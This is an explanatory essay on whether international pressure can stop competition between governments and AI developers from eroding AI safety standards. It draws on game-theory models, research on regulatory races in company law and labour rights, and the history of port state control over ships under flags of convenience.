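# Whether international pressure can stop competition from eroding AI safety standards

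## How competition could lower safety standards, and what international pressure means

Governments compete for investment in artificial intelligence (AI) and for the economic and military advantage they expect from it. AI companies compete for customers, capital and staff. Either kind of competition can give a government or company a reason to weaken a safety standard, meaning a rule or published promise that limits how a company makes, tests or releases a product to prevent harm. It matters whether pressure from other countries can stop this, because much of the harm from a badly tested AI system may fall on people who neither built nor bought it, and whose government may have no authority over its developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that private companies have less reason to invest in safety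 when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

Erosion of a standard can mean lowering it, delaying it, failing to enforce it or quietly abandoning it. The standard may be a law, such as a testing requirement that a legislature repeals, or a company's promise, such as its safety framework, the published policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The same rivalry can erode both, so people often conflate them, but they need different remedies. A trade threat that sways a government may not sway a company, and engineers who threaten to resign have little influence over a parliament. A company can also rewrite its promise without anyone's permission, while a government can seldom change a statute that way.

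Competition between companies threatens safety mainly through time pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a developer that holds a model back for more testing risks losing market share to a less cautious competitor. Economists have modeled this problem. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which itself models racing between developers, credits Armstrong and colleagues (2016) with showing how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. It also describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing one risk of disaster. The firms race forever when the risk is low and do not race at all when it is high, and a common pace is harder to keep if they can hide their capabilities from each other. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) also finds a collective-action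 problem, in which firms settle on a level of safety investment that differs from what would be best for their industry. These results are theoretical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that, in practice, several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but that evidence of their long-term effectiveness is limited.

### A race between two jurisdictions

Regulatory competition occurs when governments adjust their rules to attract or keep firms, investment or technological advantage. It becomes a race to the bottom when each government lowers its standards because others do, and all end up worse off by their own criteria. A simple game-theory model shows how this can happen even when governments are competent and well-intentioned.

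Suppose an industry is worth 10 in total to two jurisdictions, A and B. If their rules are equally strict, or equally lax, they split it 5 and 5. If one is laxer, firms drift towards it, and it gets 8 while the strict side keeps 2. Laxity also does damage: each lax jurisdiction causes 2 of harm at home and 2 of harm next door. (These numbers are stipulated for the sake of the argument and measure nothing real.)

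| | B strict | B lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A strict** | A gets 5, B gets 5 | A gets 0, B gets 6 |
| **A lax** | A gets 6, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B is strict, A gets 5 by staying strict and 8 − 2 = 6 by going lax. If B is lax, A gets 2 − 2 = 0 by staying strict and 5 − 2 − 2 = 1 by going lax too. A does better by going lax whatever B does, which makes laxity a dominant strategy. B faces the same choice, so both go lax and get 1 each, when they could have had 5 each by staying strict. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and lawyers and economists were applying it to American states' environmental rules decades ago. A 1982 article on the Cato Institute's website warned that competing states might have to accept a trade-off between jobs and clean air "that none would have chosen without such competition."

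The harm that crosses the border plays no part in A's decision. If it were zero, both sides would still go lax and end with 3 each instead of 5. In *Federalism and Environmental Regulation*, the legal scholar Richard Revesz (1997) insists that cross-border harm and a race to lower standards are separate problems. He explains that a state could keep its own air clean and still build tall chimneys near the border, so that only the neighbours breathe the smoke, which is cross-border harm without a race. AI may involve both problems. Foreigners have grounds to complain about cross-border harm, while a race gives the competing governments themselves a reason to welcome a rule that binds them all.

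If outsiders impose a penalty of 1.5 on any jurisdiction that goes lax, going lax against a strict neighbour yields 4.5, compared with 5 for staying strict. Against a lax neighbour, it yields −0.5, compared with 0. Both sides therefore stay strict. Any penalty above 1 has this effect, because each side gains only 1 by switching from strict to lax. The penalty need not match the harm done, let alone the value of the industry, but it must apply to both sides. If outsiders penalise only A, A stays strict and B goes lax. A then gets 0, less than the 1 it had when both were lax, so a government may have good reason to object to being singled out.

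The race can also disappear without any outsider. Suppose firms barely move, so that a lax jurisdiction attracts 5.5 and leaves its neighbour 4.5. A jurisdiction then does better by being strict whether its neighbour is strict (5 against 3.5) or lax (2.5 against 1). In this game laxity is the better choice only if the industry it attracts is worth more than the harm it does at home. The race therefore depends largely on regulatory arbitrage, the practice of moving, or threatening to move, to wherever the rules are laxer. Tshilidzi Marwala argues in the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage* that developers who find one country's safety audits too burdensome might take their work elsewhere, though he names no developer that has done so. Firms can also converge on stricter standards. In the "Brussels effect", European Union rules spread abroad because firms find it cheaper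 to follow one strict standard everywhere.

Revesz argues against the race-to-the-bottom theory. He asks why competition among states selling firms the right to locate there should be harmful if competition among sellers of ordinary goods is desirable. He relies on a model by Oates and Schwab (1988), in which jurisdictions compete for mobile capital by choosing a tax and a pollution limit. More capital raises wages, but attracting it means accepting more pollution. In the model, competition drives the net tax on capital to zero, and each jurisdiction tightens its pollution limit until the wages lost by tightening it further equal what residents would pay for the cleaner air. That limit is the best one for society, so competition does not cause a race to the bottom in the model.

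The result depends on the assumptions that no pollution crosses the border and that new capital brings residents only higher wages. Revesz concedes that if a government also earns net tax revenue from each firm it attracts, it will relax its standards too much in order to attract more. If it subsidises firms for prestige, it will make its standards too strict. A government that expects both revenue and strategic influence from an AI industry looks closer to the case in which standards fall, and AI's harms could cross borders.

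His other objection, that jurisdictions compete on many things at once, is harder to dismiss. If every state must meet a high environmental standard, a state that had been attracting firms by allowing more pollution may start to cut worker safety instead. By the same logic, if outsiders protect a requirement to test AI models before release, jurisdictions might weaken their rules on incident reporting or legal liability.

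### When a company gives in

International pressure consists of costs, or threats of cost, that actors at least partly outside a country place on a government or firm inside it. For a government, the game gives the test: the penalty must exceed what laxity gains. Baron and Diermeier (2005), in *Strategic Activism and Nonmarket Strategy*, supply the equivalent for a firm. In their model an activist makes a demand, promises a reward for accepting it and threatens harm for refusing. The firm concedes only if

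π(x_D) + r ≥ π(x_0) − h

Here x_0 is the firm's current practice, x_D the practice the activist demands, π the profit that goes with each, r the reward and h the harm. A threat may also come to nothing. Baron and Diermeier allow for this with a probability s that the activist can raise the money to deliver either the reward or the harm. Put that in, rearrange, and the compliance condition reads

s(h + r) ≥ π(x_0) − π(x_D)

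On the left is what the firm can expect to lose by refusing, and on the right is what it costs to comply.

The harm h may be lost sales, a damaged reputation, trouble hiring or more expensive capital. The reward r may be public praise, a seal of approval or a credible promise to leave the firm alone afterwards. Baron and Diermeier expect campaigners to rely on harm, partly because rewards are expensive. Somebody has to keep auditing the firms that carry the seal, for example. The probability s depends on the campaigners' money and reputation. The Rainforest Action Network (RAN), an American environmental group that provides many of Baron and Diermeier's examples, expected a campaign to last three to five years and cost $1 million a year. It campaigned against two Mitsubishi companies for eight years, even though success looked unlikely from early on, which gave later targets reason to take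 its threats seriously.

Competition between AI companies affects the right-hand side, because the cost of complying includes business lost to rivals as well as the direct expense. Suppose extra testing would cost a developer 20, and the delay would lose it business worth 50 to competitors. Outsiders threaten harm of 200 and offer no reward, and the developer thinks there is a 0.3 chance that they follow through. It expects to lose 60 by refusing and 70 by complying, so it refuses. The outsiders could try to make the threat bigger or more believable, or they could make the same demand of the competitors. If doing so cuts the lost business from 50 to 10, complying costs 30, and the developer gives in to the same threat. Firms understand this. After Citigroup conceded to RAN over its lending, its chief executive offered to phone the two competitors that RAN planned to press next, JP Morgan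 Chase and Bank of America, and encourage both to follow Citigroup's example.

The condition does not cover everyone. Baron and Diermeier assume that some firms are "recalcitrant" and will refuse on principle whatever the arithmetic.

### The channels of pressure

Market-access pressure makes the right to sell or operate in a territory depend on meeting its standard. The threat is credible because a government with a law and a regulator can usually carry it out. However, a company would lose only its business in that territory, and a developer may prefer to abandon a small market. This has led to interest in joint action by middle powers, which are countries with sizeable markets or diplomatic weight that host few or no frontier developers (companies training AI models at or near the highest current capability). PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by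 Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr to make access to the combined markets of such countries conditional on independent audits and testing before release.

Reputational pressure works by publicising a breach so that customers, staff, investors or voters punish it. Baron and Diermeier report that the Rainforest Action Network (RAN) avoided the word "boycott" because it had concluded that it could rarely show a target had lost sales. It attacked the brand instead. Reputational pressure works best on companies the public knows. Baron and Diermeier cite a study of campaigns against animal testing that succeeded with cosmetics firms and failed with pharmaceutical companies. Campaigners may still be able to reach a lesser-known firm through its well-known customers. RAN wanted the timber company Boise Cascade to stop logging old-growth forest, so it first targeted the copy-shop chain Kinko's and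 the home-improvement retailers Home Depot and Lowe's. After they agreed to stop selling old-growth products, Boise Cascade stood to lose part of its market and gave way. The same approach might work on an AI developer that sells mainly to other businesses.

Campaigners can also press the companies that provide a firm's financial services. RAN pressed banks that financed damaging projects in poorer countries, and a radical animal-rights group targeted the bank, insurance broker and auditor of the testing company Huntingdon Life Sciences. Insurers also have some power over their clients, since they can charge more or refuse cover when a client takes too few precautions. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) examines whether that could restrain frontier AI, and identifies as an obstacle the mismatch between the short-term pressure to dominate the market and the long-term demands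 of safety.

Employees can put pressure on a company by protesting or leaving, and potential recruits can refuse to join. When employees leave for a competitor, the company loses their skills and the competitor gains them. Strictly speaking, protests by staff at headquarters are domestic pressure. Staff pressure is international only when the staff work in offices abroad or act together with people in other countries.

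Diplomacy is pressure by governments on other governments, through negotiation, trade measures or the offer of a treaty. In the game, it supplies the penalty, which must be larger when the lax side has more to gain. If the lax side took the whole industry, raising its payoff from 8 to 10, outsiders would have to impose a penalty of more than 3 instead of just over 1. This is one way to understand the objection reported in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, that no pause could last while the United States and China desperately fear falling behind each other. Governments can also use diplomacy to weaken safety rules, for example by threatening tariffs against a country unless it loosens its safety law.

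### Recruiting allies abroad

*Activists Beyond Borders* (1998), by Margaret Keck and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how local activists whose government blocks them can turn to international non-governmental organisations (NGOs), which rally foreign governments or international institutions to put pressure on that government. The pattern became known as the boomerang because the campaign leaves the country and comes back with more force.

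According to E-International Relations' *From Transnational to Transcalar*, an essay introducing a 2022 book that revises the theory, many scholars who applied Keck and Sikkink's work assumed that the local activists were in poor countries and their allies in rich ones, although the work had broader implications. This matters for AI because the blocked campaigners may well be American and the allies they need may be in Delhi or Brasília. The essay also explains how governments can disrupt the boomerang pattern. Several have restricted foreign funding for domestic organisations, and groups in Egypt, Russia, India and elsewhere have closed or moved as a result.

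*Inverting the Boomerang* (2016) describes the reverse case, in which international NGOs meet an obstacle at the international level and recruit local activists to help them overcome it. People generally see an ordinary boomerang campaign, in which locals ask outsiders for help, as representing those locals. That perception is less secure when the outsiders asked for help, and a government under pressure can more easily call the campaign foreign interference.

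### Preventing a cut, undoing one, and asking for more

Pressure can aim to deter a reduction in a standard, to reverse a reduction already made, or to raise a standard higher than it has ever been. Most of RAN's campaigns had the third aim. In the two-jurisdiction game, deterring and reversing are equally hard because a penalty of just over 1 is enough for either. In practice, reversing is harder, for reasons the game leaves out. A company that has dropped a safety test has already reassigned the testers and promised customers an earlier date, and its competitors may have dropped the test too. To restore the test, it must publicly give up a benefit it now has, whereas a company that is deterred only forgoes a gain it has not yet had.

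Deterrence is also the hardest of these to observe, because when it works the threat is never carried out. Lowe's agreed to RAN's demands before RAN had run a single advertisement, so a count of advertisements would have missed the campaign. Firms also change their practices before any activist approaches them. In Baron and Diermeier's worked example, the change that prevents a campaign is less than half of what the campaign would have demanded, which makes it even easier to overlook. Firms make these early changes only if the activist can credibly promise to hold off afterwards. Otherwise a firm that improves early faces a new demand on top of the improvement, so it does better to wait.

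When a standard survives, either pressure protected it or nobody seriously meant to cut it. Telling which requires knowing what would have happened without the pressure, which is the counterfactual problem. Simple tallies are misleading in both directions. They include standards that fell despite pressure but miss the cuts that pressure prevented, because those go unrecorded, so pressure looks weaker than it is. On the other hand, activists pick targets they expect to yield, so their success rate is weak evidence of how the average company would respond.

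Comparison helps when there are enough cases. Baron and Diermeier cite Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), who found that firms cut toxic emissions further than the law required, and cut them more in states with more environmentalists. This is not conclusive, because firms in those states may have been expecting stricter laws. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers to compare, so researchers must rely more on timing and documents, such as a draft that officials withdrew soon after a threat, or a company's own account of why it changed its mind.

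## Whether competition between jurisdictions has lowered standards before

The claim that competition lowers standards has four premises: firms can move between jurisdictions, rules cost them enough to make moving worthwhile, governments see this and loosen their rules, and the result is worse than a common standard would be. Researchers have tested these premises for decades on company law, labour rights and pollution, and the results are mixed.

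### Company law, where moving is cheapest

An American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business. Its choice determines only which state's law governs disputes between its directors and shareholders, so moving costs it very little. In 1974 the legal scholar William Cary argued that this had led states into a "race for the bottom" in protecting shareholders against abuse by managers (Ahdieh 2012). In his account, Delaware relied on revenue from company charters, so it wrote its law to suit managers, who controlled the choice of state and preferred lax duties. Cary wanted Congress to adopt federal standards.

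Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that the same competition gave shareholders what they wanted. He argued that investors pay less for shares in a company whose governing law leaves them open to abuse, so managers who choose such a law find it harder to raise capital. Both men accepted that companies move and that states respond, but they disagreed about whether the result was bad. Other scholars have since doubted that the states compete much, because the great majority of companies that don't incorporate in Delaware incorporate in the state where they have their headquarters.

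Winter's defence works only if the potential victims help to set the price, as shareholders can by refusing to buy shares when they expect a lax law to hurt them. But an AI system can harm people who never bought it, and they have no purchase to withhold. Even if Winter was right about Delaware, his argument therefore offers little reassurance about AI safety rules.

### Whether rules make firms move

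Most rules are harder to escape than Delaware's corporate law. A company that wants to avoid a pollution limit must move its factory away from its workers, suppliers and customers. In 2017, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato reviewed the research on environmental rules and concluded that the effects on competitiveness are generally small. They found some short-run loss of trade, jobs and plants, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy.

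AI developers also use a lot of energy, but that may make it harder for them to move. Smuha (2021), in *From a 'Race to AI' to a 'Race to AI Regulation'*, expects the cost of moving AI staff, capital and infrastructure to be considerable, because developers depend on large energy and data facilities and many countries are tightening immigration. She adds that good evidence is lacking. OpenAI has told the British government that companies choose where to train their models according to regulatory clarity, infrastructure cost and ease of compliance. If so, developers can more easily avoid a rule about how they train models than a rule about what they may sell, since a developer that moves its training abroad must still follow the sales rule to keep its customers.

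The legal scholar Anu Bradford blames the lag of Europe's technology companies behind America's far more on fragmented capital markets, punitive bankruptcy law, restrictive immigration policy and inflexible labour markets than on digital regulation. She accepts, though, that regulation imposes real costs, especially on smaller firms.

Governments may respond to threats to relocate that nobody would carry out. In a survey by the industry group Tech Nation, 43% of British founders said they were actively considering moving their headquarters abroad, though considering a move is far from making one. Yet Britain delayed a general AI bill, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) attributes the delay to fear that prescriptive rules would scare off investment.

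### Whether governments copy each other's cuts

The most direct evidence of a race comes from labour rights. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A race to the bottom in labor standards?*, examined 135 countries over 17 years and found that when other countries cut their labour standards, a country tends to cut its own. An earlier version, Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, covers 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002 and sets out the method in detail. It estimates

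LR(i,t) = β(i) + ρ Σ ω(j,t) LR(j,t) + βX(i,t) + ε(i,t)

Here LR(i,t) is the labour-rights score of country i in year t, and the sum is the average score of all other countries, weighted by the size of their economies. X holds other influences, such as income, openness to trade and the country's own past score. The coefficient ρ measures how strongly a country follows the rest, and a positive value means that standards move together.

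Estimating ρ is difficult because Brazil, for example, may be reacting to Mexico while Mexico reacts to Brazil. Davies and Vadlamannati deal with this by predicting other countries' scores from past values and from features of those countries that should not depend on Brazil's labour policy. They find that when standards elsewhere fall by one standard deviation, a country lowers its own by 3.8%, a modest response that falls far short of a matching cut.

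The scores come from an index of 37 kinds of violation, such as limits on the right to strike or to bargain collectively. The index scores laws and violations in practice separately, and the interdependence appears mainly in practice. Davies and Vadlamannati suggest that some governments may pass labour-friendly laws for show and then compete for investment by ignoring breaches, though others may be unable to enforce their laws. Countries followed each other most closely where standards were already low. The index leaves out minimum wages and working conditions, so the study covers only part of what people usually mean by labour standards.

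A positive ρ could also result from a race to the top, in which workers see better treatment abroad and demand it at home. Davies and Vadlamannati rule this out because both laws and practices worsened over the period. A worldwide decline with some other cause might produce the same correlation, but they point out that the correlation should then have appeared in laws as much as in enforcement. This is reasonable evidence of a race, though it does not show that cutting standards attracted investment, and studies disagree about whether it does. Davies and Vadlamannati observe that politicians only need to believe that cutting standards attracts investment for a race to start.

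Im and McLaren (2021) are more sceptical. Their model assumes that stronger labour rights can only deter multinational companies, which should favour a race to the bottom. But those rights also transfer income from the foreign company to domestic workers, which gives a government that hosts multinationals a reason to strengthen them. Because these effects work in opposite directions, the theory gives no reason to expect a race to the bottom or to the top, and their preliminary data show no strong effect of globalisation on labour rights.

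Gareth Porter argued in 1999, about pollution in industrialising countries, that competition may leave standards "stuck at the bottom" rather than push them down, as is usually assumed. No government lowers its rules, but none dares to raise them. A study that looks only for cuts would miss this. It may be the more likely danger for AI, where many safety rules do not exist yet. Britain, for example, repealed nothing when it delayed its bill. The labour findings suggest also examining the regulator's budget, staff and record of penalties, since a government can leave a safety law intact and stop enforcing it.

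### Whether competition does harm

Charles Tiebout gave the classic defence of competition between jurisdictions in 1956. In his model, towns offer different combinations of taxes and services, and people move to the town that suits them, so a town that offers poor value loses residents. Oates and Schwab extended the idea to pollution in 1988, in the model described earlier. From 1992, Revesz relied on that model to argue that fear of a race to the bottom could not justify federal environmental law. If they are right, a low standard may be what residents want, given what they would have to give up for a stricter one.

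Smuha lists the conditions under which competition between jurisdictions turns out well. Governments must be free to set their own rules, know how well other countries' rules work, and be able to change course quickly. Firms and people must be able to switch jurisdictions cheaply, and the rules must not cause significant harm elsewhere. She finds that AI clearly meets only the first condition. Comparing countries' rules takes a team of specialist lawyers, legislatures are slow, and moving is expensive.

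If developers cannot leave easily, no government learns from their departure that its rules are bad, which weakens Tiebout's case. The difficulty of moving also weakens the case for a race to the bottom, as in the earlier game when firms barely moved.

Harm abroad is the more serious failure. A careless government usually puts its own citizens at risk, which gives it some reason to be careful. Smuha points out that this reason disappears when a system is built only for export or for use against foreigners, such as in cyberattacks or election meddling. The reason is also weak when the damage takes years to appear. In these cases, residents can be content with a standard that leaves foreigners in danger.

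### How strict standards spread

Limits on car exhaust are the standard example of competition pushing rules upwards. Federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the United States, and manufacturers who wanted to sell in its large market had to build cleaner cars. In 1990 Congress raised the national limits to California's level and allowed California to tighten its own further. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect in 1995. He found a similar pattern in Europe, where German carmakers that already met American limits for export supported tighter European rules. Labour rights may spread similarly. Greenhill and colleagues (2009), whom Davies and Vadlamannati cite, describe a California effect that works through trade between pairs of countries.

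Bradford explains when the European Union can raise standards worldwide. It needs a market too large for firms to abandon, officials with the expertise and powers to enforce its rules, and the political will to make those rules strict. The rules must also apply to something that cannot leave, such as European consumers, rather than to capital, which can. Finally, making one product to the strictest standard must cost firms less than making different versions for different markets.

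This last condition explains why some AI rules would change products worldwide and others would not. If a regulator requires a developer to test a model for dangerous capabilities and correct what it finds, the developer will probably sell the corrected model everywhere, because training a second one is expensive. But if a rule limits what a chatbot may say to users, the developer can filter answers by country. Developers can also easily vary release dates by country. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold note that Apple adopted USB-C chargers worldwide after the EU required them, whereas Meta and Apple delayed or avoided launching their latest AI models in Europe, citing legal uncertainty. Such delays give Europeans some protection but don't protect people elsewhere.

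Strict rules can also spread through politics, as Smuha describes. Suppose country A has a large market and regulates first. Exporters in country B adapt to A's rules and bear costs that their purely domestic competitors avoid, so they lobby their own government to impose the same rules on everyone. B ends up with A's standard, which A's firms have had longer to get used to. Smuha took this as a reason for governments to regulate early, and in 2021 she expected a "race to AI regulation" alongside the race to build the technology. Several countries had already imitated the EU's data protection law.

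Smuha's prediction has held up only in part. The EU passed its AI Act, but in January 2025 the United States revoked its previous president's order on AI safety. Her mechanism also gives most of the influence to exporters in country B. If B's leading companies have enough customers at home, or enough allies in government, they may lobby against country A's law instead.

Lancieri and colleagues include this kind of resistance in their account, which treats regulation as a sequence of moves. A government decides whether to regulate, companies comply or evade, and the government then tightens enforcement or tolerates the evasion. Companies may finally leave the market. At any stage they can also try to capture the regulator, so that it serves their interests instead of the public's. Lancieri and colleagues say that technology companies captured the Irish privacy regulator and so prevented enforcement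 of the EU's data protection law. If that is right, companies weakened the law within the EU even as it spread abroad, which resembles the gap between law and practice in the labour data.

Governments face a trade-off, according to Lancieri's *AI regulation* (2025). If rules differ, firms can exploit the laxest, but if every country enforces its own rules, companies must build separate products and lose economies of scale. Groups of like-minded countries may agree on common rules to avoid both problems. Lancieri and colleagues consider a Brussels effect for AI unlikely in the short to medium term, because governments treat AI as a matter of security and industrial policy. They expect countries to insist on independence in areas such as computing infrastructure and training data, and to cooperate where they benefit from it.

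Smuha warns that negotiators may settle on a common standard only as strict as the least protective government will accept. If they choose badly, the whole world makes the same mistake, and no country has different rules that others could learn from. She would harmonise the rules whose absence harms other countries and leave the rest to competition. By that test, rules against catastrophic misuse of AI should be harmonised.

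### The argument that regulation forfeits a lead

Many officials now defend light regulation by arguing that a country that slows its own AI developers hands the lead to a rival, an argument that has little to do with investment. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", and OpenAI and Google made similar arguments to the American government. China has also eased regulation for the sake of speed. Its 2023 rules on generative AI dropped the draft's blanket licensing requirement but kept security assessments and strict control of content.

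Abiri thinks this reasoning rests on three false premises: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow development enough to matter, and that arriving first brings more security than hasty development takes away.

He cites the narrowing gap between the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on users' preferences, as evidence against a lasting lead. The gap shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times China's AI computing capacity and attracted $109 billion of private investment in 2024, compared with $9.3 billion in China. Researchers change jobs, companies publish their models, and the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly.

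This evidence is good but limited. On MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year, but by then the best models were close to full marks, which left little room for a gap. Equal scores also do not mean equal power, because a country with ten times the computing capacity can run many more copies of a model that is no better than its rival's. That may matter a great deal for intelligence work or cyber defence.

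Abiri relies mostly on evidence from other industries to assess whether rules slow developers down. Firms in a British programme that lets financial companies test products under supervision reached the market faster, and those that completed it attracted 6.6 times as much investment as their peers. But promising firms are more likely to enter and finish such a programme, so the comparison exaggerates its effect. He concedes that poorly designed rules do harm, citing the Dodd-Frank Act, which raised American banks' costs by over $50 billion a year and burdened small banks disproportionately.

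His Chinese example creates a difficulty for his argument. To show that China regulates too, he reports that the search company Baidu had to hold back its chatbot for roughly six months while officials assessed it. But he also argues that leads last only months, and if so, a six-month delay is long. He can reply that such a short lead was not worth much, and that most leading Chinese models later cleared the process within weeks. The first reply makes his whole argument depend on his third premise, the security value of being ahead.

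Abiri concedes that giving up oversight might be rational if a year of superiority let a country secure its critical infrastructure or achieve a breakthrough in defence. A 2018 report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued that early leaders gain advantages that compound until nobody can catch them. Abiri replies that haste also spreads the means of cyberattack and biological attack, and that rivals soon have whatever the leader has. Neither side can prove its case from past technologies. His argument is strongest for safety tests that take weeks, because such a short delay does little harm even if a short lead is valuable.

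### A model of the race

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, modeled when developers in a race skip safety precautions and when regulation would help. Developers must complete W steps to win a prize B, and whoever is ahead also earns a smaller benefit b at each step. A developer that takes precautions gives up some of its payoff at every step and moves at speed 1. Skipping them avoids that loss and raises its speed to s, which is greater than 1, but with probability p it suffers a disaster and loses everything. Developers who tie split the gains. Over time, developers imitate whoever does best.

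When the finish is close, the prize outweighs everything earned on the way, and the arithmetic is short. Measure payoffs per step, in units of B/W. Two safe developers get ½ each. Two unsafe ones finish sooner and may lose it all, so each can expect s(1 − p)/2. Everyone therefore does better under safety when

p > 1 − 1/s

An unsafe developer facing a safe one takes the whole prize and can expect s(1 − p), while the safe one gets nothing. Safety spreads only if it does better on average against an opponent who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, which requires

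p > 1 − 1/(3s)

Suppose cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. If the probability of disaster is above 0.78, developers take care without being told to. If it is below 0.33, they all gain by hurrying, and rules would only slow them down. Han and colleagues call the range between these thresholds the dilemma zone. At a probability of 0.6, for example, two safe developers get 0.5 each and two unsafe ones get 0.3 each, but a developer who cuts corners against a safe rival gets 0.6. Regulation helps in this range because developers again face a prisoner's dilemma.

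In the upper part of the zone, by contrast, a developer that trusts its rival to be safe has no reason to cut corners. At p = 0.7, cutting corners against a safe rival yields only 0.45, less than the 0.5 it would get by being safe too. Unsafe behaviour still tends to spread, because a safe developer that misjudges its rival gets nothing. These developers need proof of what the others are doing more than they need a threat of punishment.

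If the end of the race is far off, the gains at each step matter more than the prize, and safe developers usually prevail in the simulations unless the risk of disaster is low. When that risk is low, Han and colleagues find that encouraging developers to take more risks would raise total benefits, so a safety rule could do harm. They conclude that regulators need to know how close the race is to its end.

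Nobody has measured s or p for real AI developers, so we cannot tell from the model which zone they are in. The model also counts only the developers' own payoffs. The same is true of a variant in which the developers share the damage among themselves, which leaves the thresholds unchanged. If a disaster also harmed people outside the race, safety would be better for society at values of p well below 0.33, where the developers would still prefer to hurry. Foreign governments represent many of those people, so they would have reason to ask for rules that every developer opposed.

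### When the prize is strategic advantage

Most of the older evidence concerns governments that wanted factories or tax revenue. A government that wants its AI developers to be first can have a reason to cut safety rules even if those developers could not move abroad. That reason depends on how long the rules delay a developer and whether its rivals wait too, so the finding that environmental rules rarely drive firms abroad is not relevant to it.

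Countries in this kind of rivalry could still adopt a common standard. If the same rule slows two countries equally, the leader stays ahead and neither loses ground. Cheating is the greater obstacle, because a government may not learn that a foreign laboratory has skipped its safety tests until the model is in use. A government competing for investment, by contrast, can see a factory open across the border. Abiri reports that American officials opposed a global pause because authoritarian rivals would ignore it, while China warned against any framework that might contain its progress.

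Outsiders also have a harder time making the penalty large enough. A government that cut its rules to attract a car plant might restore them if it would otherwise lose export sales worth more than the plant, but one that believes AI will decide the military balance may accept almost any loss of trade. Other countries can still press the companies, which need foreign customers whatever their government believes. They may also be able to offer rival governments inspection by a party that both have some reason to trust, which the rivals cannot easily provide for themselves.

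## Ship safety: lax flags and port inspections

A shipowner can change the law that governs a ship by registering it in another country, and governments have competed for this business for about a century. The ship keeps its routes and customers, so the owner gives up very little by switching. Competition should therefore be as likely to lower standards in shipping as anywhere, but governments and trade unions in other countries have found ways to resist it.

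### Why owners changed flags

On the high seas, a ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies. Global Financial Integrity, a Washington research group, describes flagging as the way the international community delegates responsibility for what ships do. The flag state sets the rules for the crew and certifies that the ship meets the safety treaties the state has signed. It often leaves the technical surveys to a classification society, a private body that charges the shipowner to check the hull and machinery.

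Traditional maritime countries generally registered only ships owned by their own citizens, and many required the owners to hire national crews. Panama began accepting ships from almost anyone in the 1920s, and Liberia did the same in the late 1940s. An American or Greek owner could use one of these open registries for a fee, pay little or no tax on profits, and hire sailors wherever wages were lowest. Trade unions called this a flag of convenience.

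A ship registry earns money from every ship it attracts, so one that enforces safety rules strictly risks losing customers to one that doesn't. In *Flagging Standards* (2006), the political scientist Elizabeth DeSombre explains how this can lead states to compete for ships by regulating them less strictly. People elsewhere bear much of the damage. An unseaworthy tanker threatens coasts far from the country that certified it, and a sailor with unpaid wages may have to complain to a government on another continent.

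### From an oil spill to shared inspections

In 1978 several western European maritime authorities drew up the Hague Memorandum, an agreement to check living and working conditions on ships. It was about to take effect when the Amoco Cadiz, a Liberian-flagged tanker, ran aground off Brittany on 16 March and spilled more than 220,000 tons of crude oil. *History • Mission*, from the German flag authorities (Deutsche Flagge), attributes the accident to a steering failure, poor monitoring of the ship's condition, inadequate crew training and weak safety management.

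The public outcry persuaded governments to extend the agreement to safety and pollution, according to the Paris MoU, the organisation that grew out of that agreement. Fourteen European countries signed the Paris Memorandum of Understanding on Port State Control in January 1982. It now has 27 members, including Canada and most of coastal Europe. The other members suspended Russia in May 2022.

These governments had no say over how Liberia ran its registry, but they had authority over ships in their own ports. Their inspectors checked foreign ships against existing international conventions, seven at first, rather than new safety rules. Many flag states had accepted these conventions, but some did not enforce them. Inspectors also applied them to ships registered in countries that had never ratified them, so owners could not avoid these standards by choosing one of those countries' flags.

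An inspector first checks the ship's certificates, then inspects further if there are clear grounds to think the ship's condition doesn't match them. If the ship is too dangerous to sail, the inspector detains it until the owner has made repairs. Shipowners and classification societies were very sceptical of the scheme at first, according to SWZ Maritime, a Dutch trade magazine.

The countries had to act together because ports compete too. If Rotterdam alone had detained unsafe ships, their owners could have unloaded in Antwerp. Each country therefore agreed to inspect a quarter of the foreign ships calling at its ports, and they shared the results.

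The Paris MoU also publishes a white, a grey and a black list of flags, based on how often its inspectors detain each flag's ships. A simple ranking by detention rate would be unreliable for small fleets, in which two or three bad ships make a large difference. Instead, the organisation tests each flag against an allowance of 7%. A flag with N inspections over three years goes on the black list if its detentions exceed

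0.07N + 0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

and on the white list if they fall below

0.07N − 0.5 − 1.645 × √(0.07 × 0.93 × N)

Flags between the black-list and white-list limits are grey, and those with fewer than 30 inspections are not listed. The factor 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence that a flag's record is not just luck. Cameroon had 44 detentions in 138 inspections from 2023 to 2025, against a black-list limit of 15. Panama had 338 detentions in 5,731 inspections, which put it under the white-list limit of 369. Its detention rate of 5.9% was still well above the regional average, so being on the white list doesn't prove that a flag has an excellent record.

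Since 2011, how often inspectors visit a ship has depended on its risk. A low-risk ship is due for inspection every 24 to 36 months, a standard-risk ship every 10 to 12 months and a high-risk ship every 5 to 6 months. Members must inspect any overdue ship that calls at their ports.

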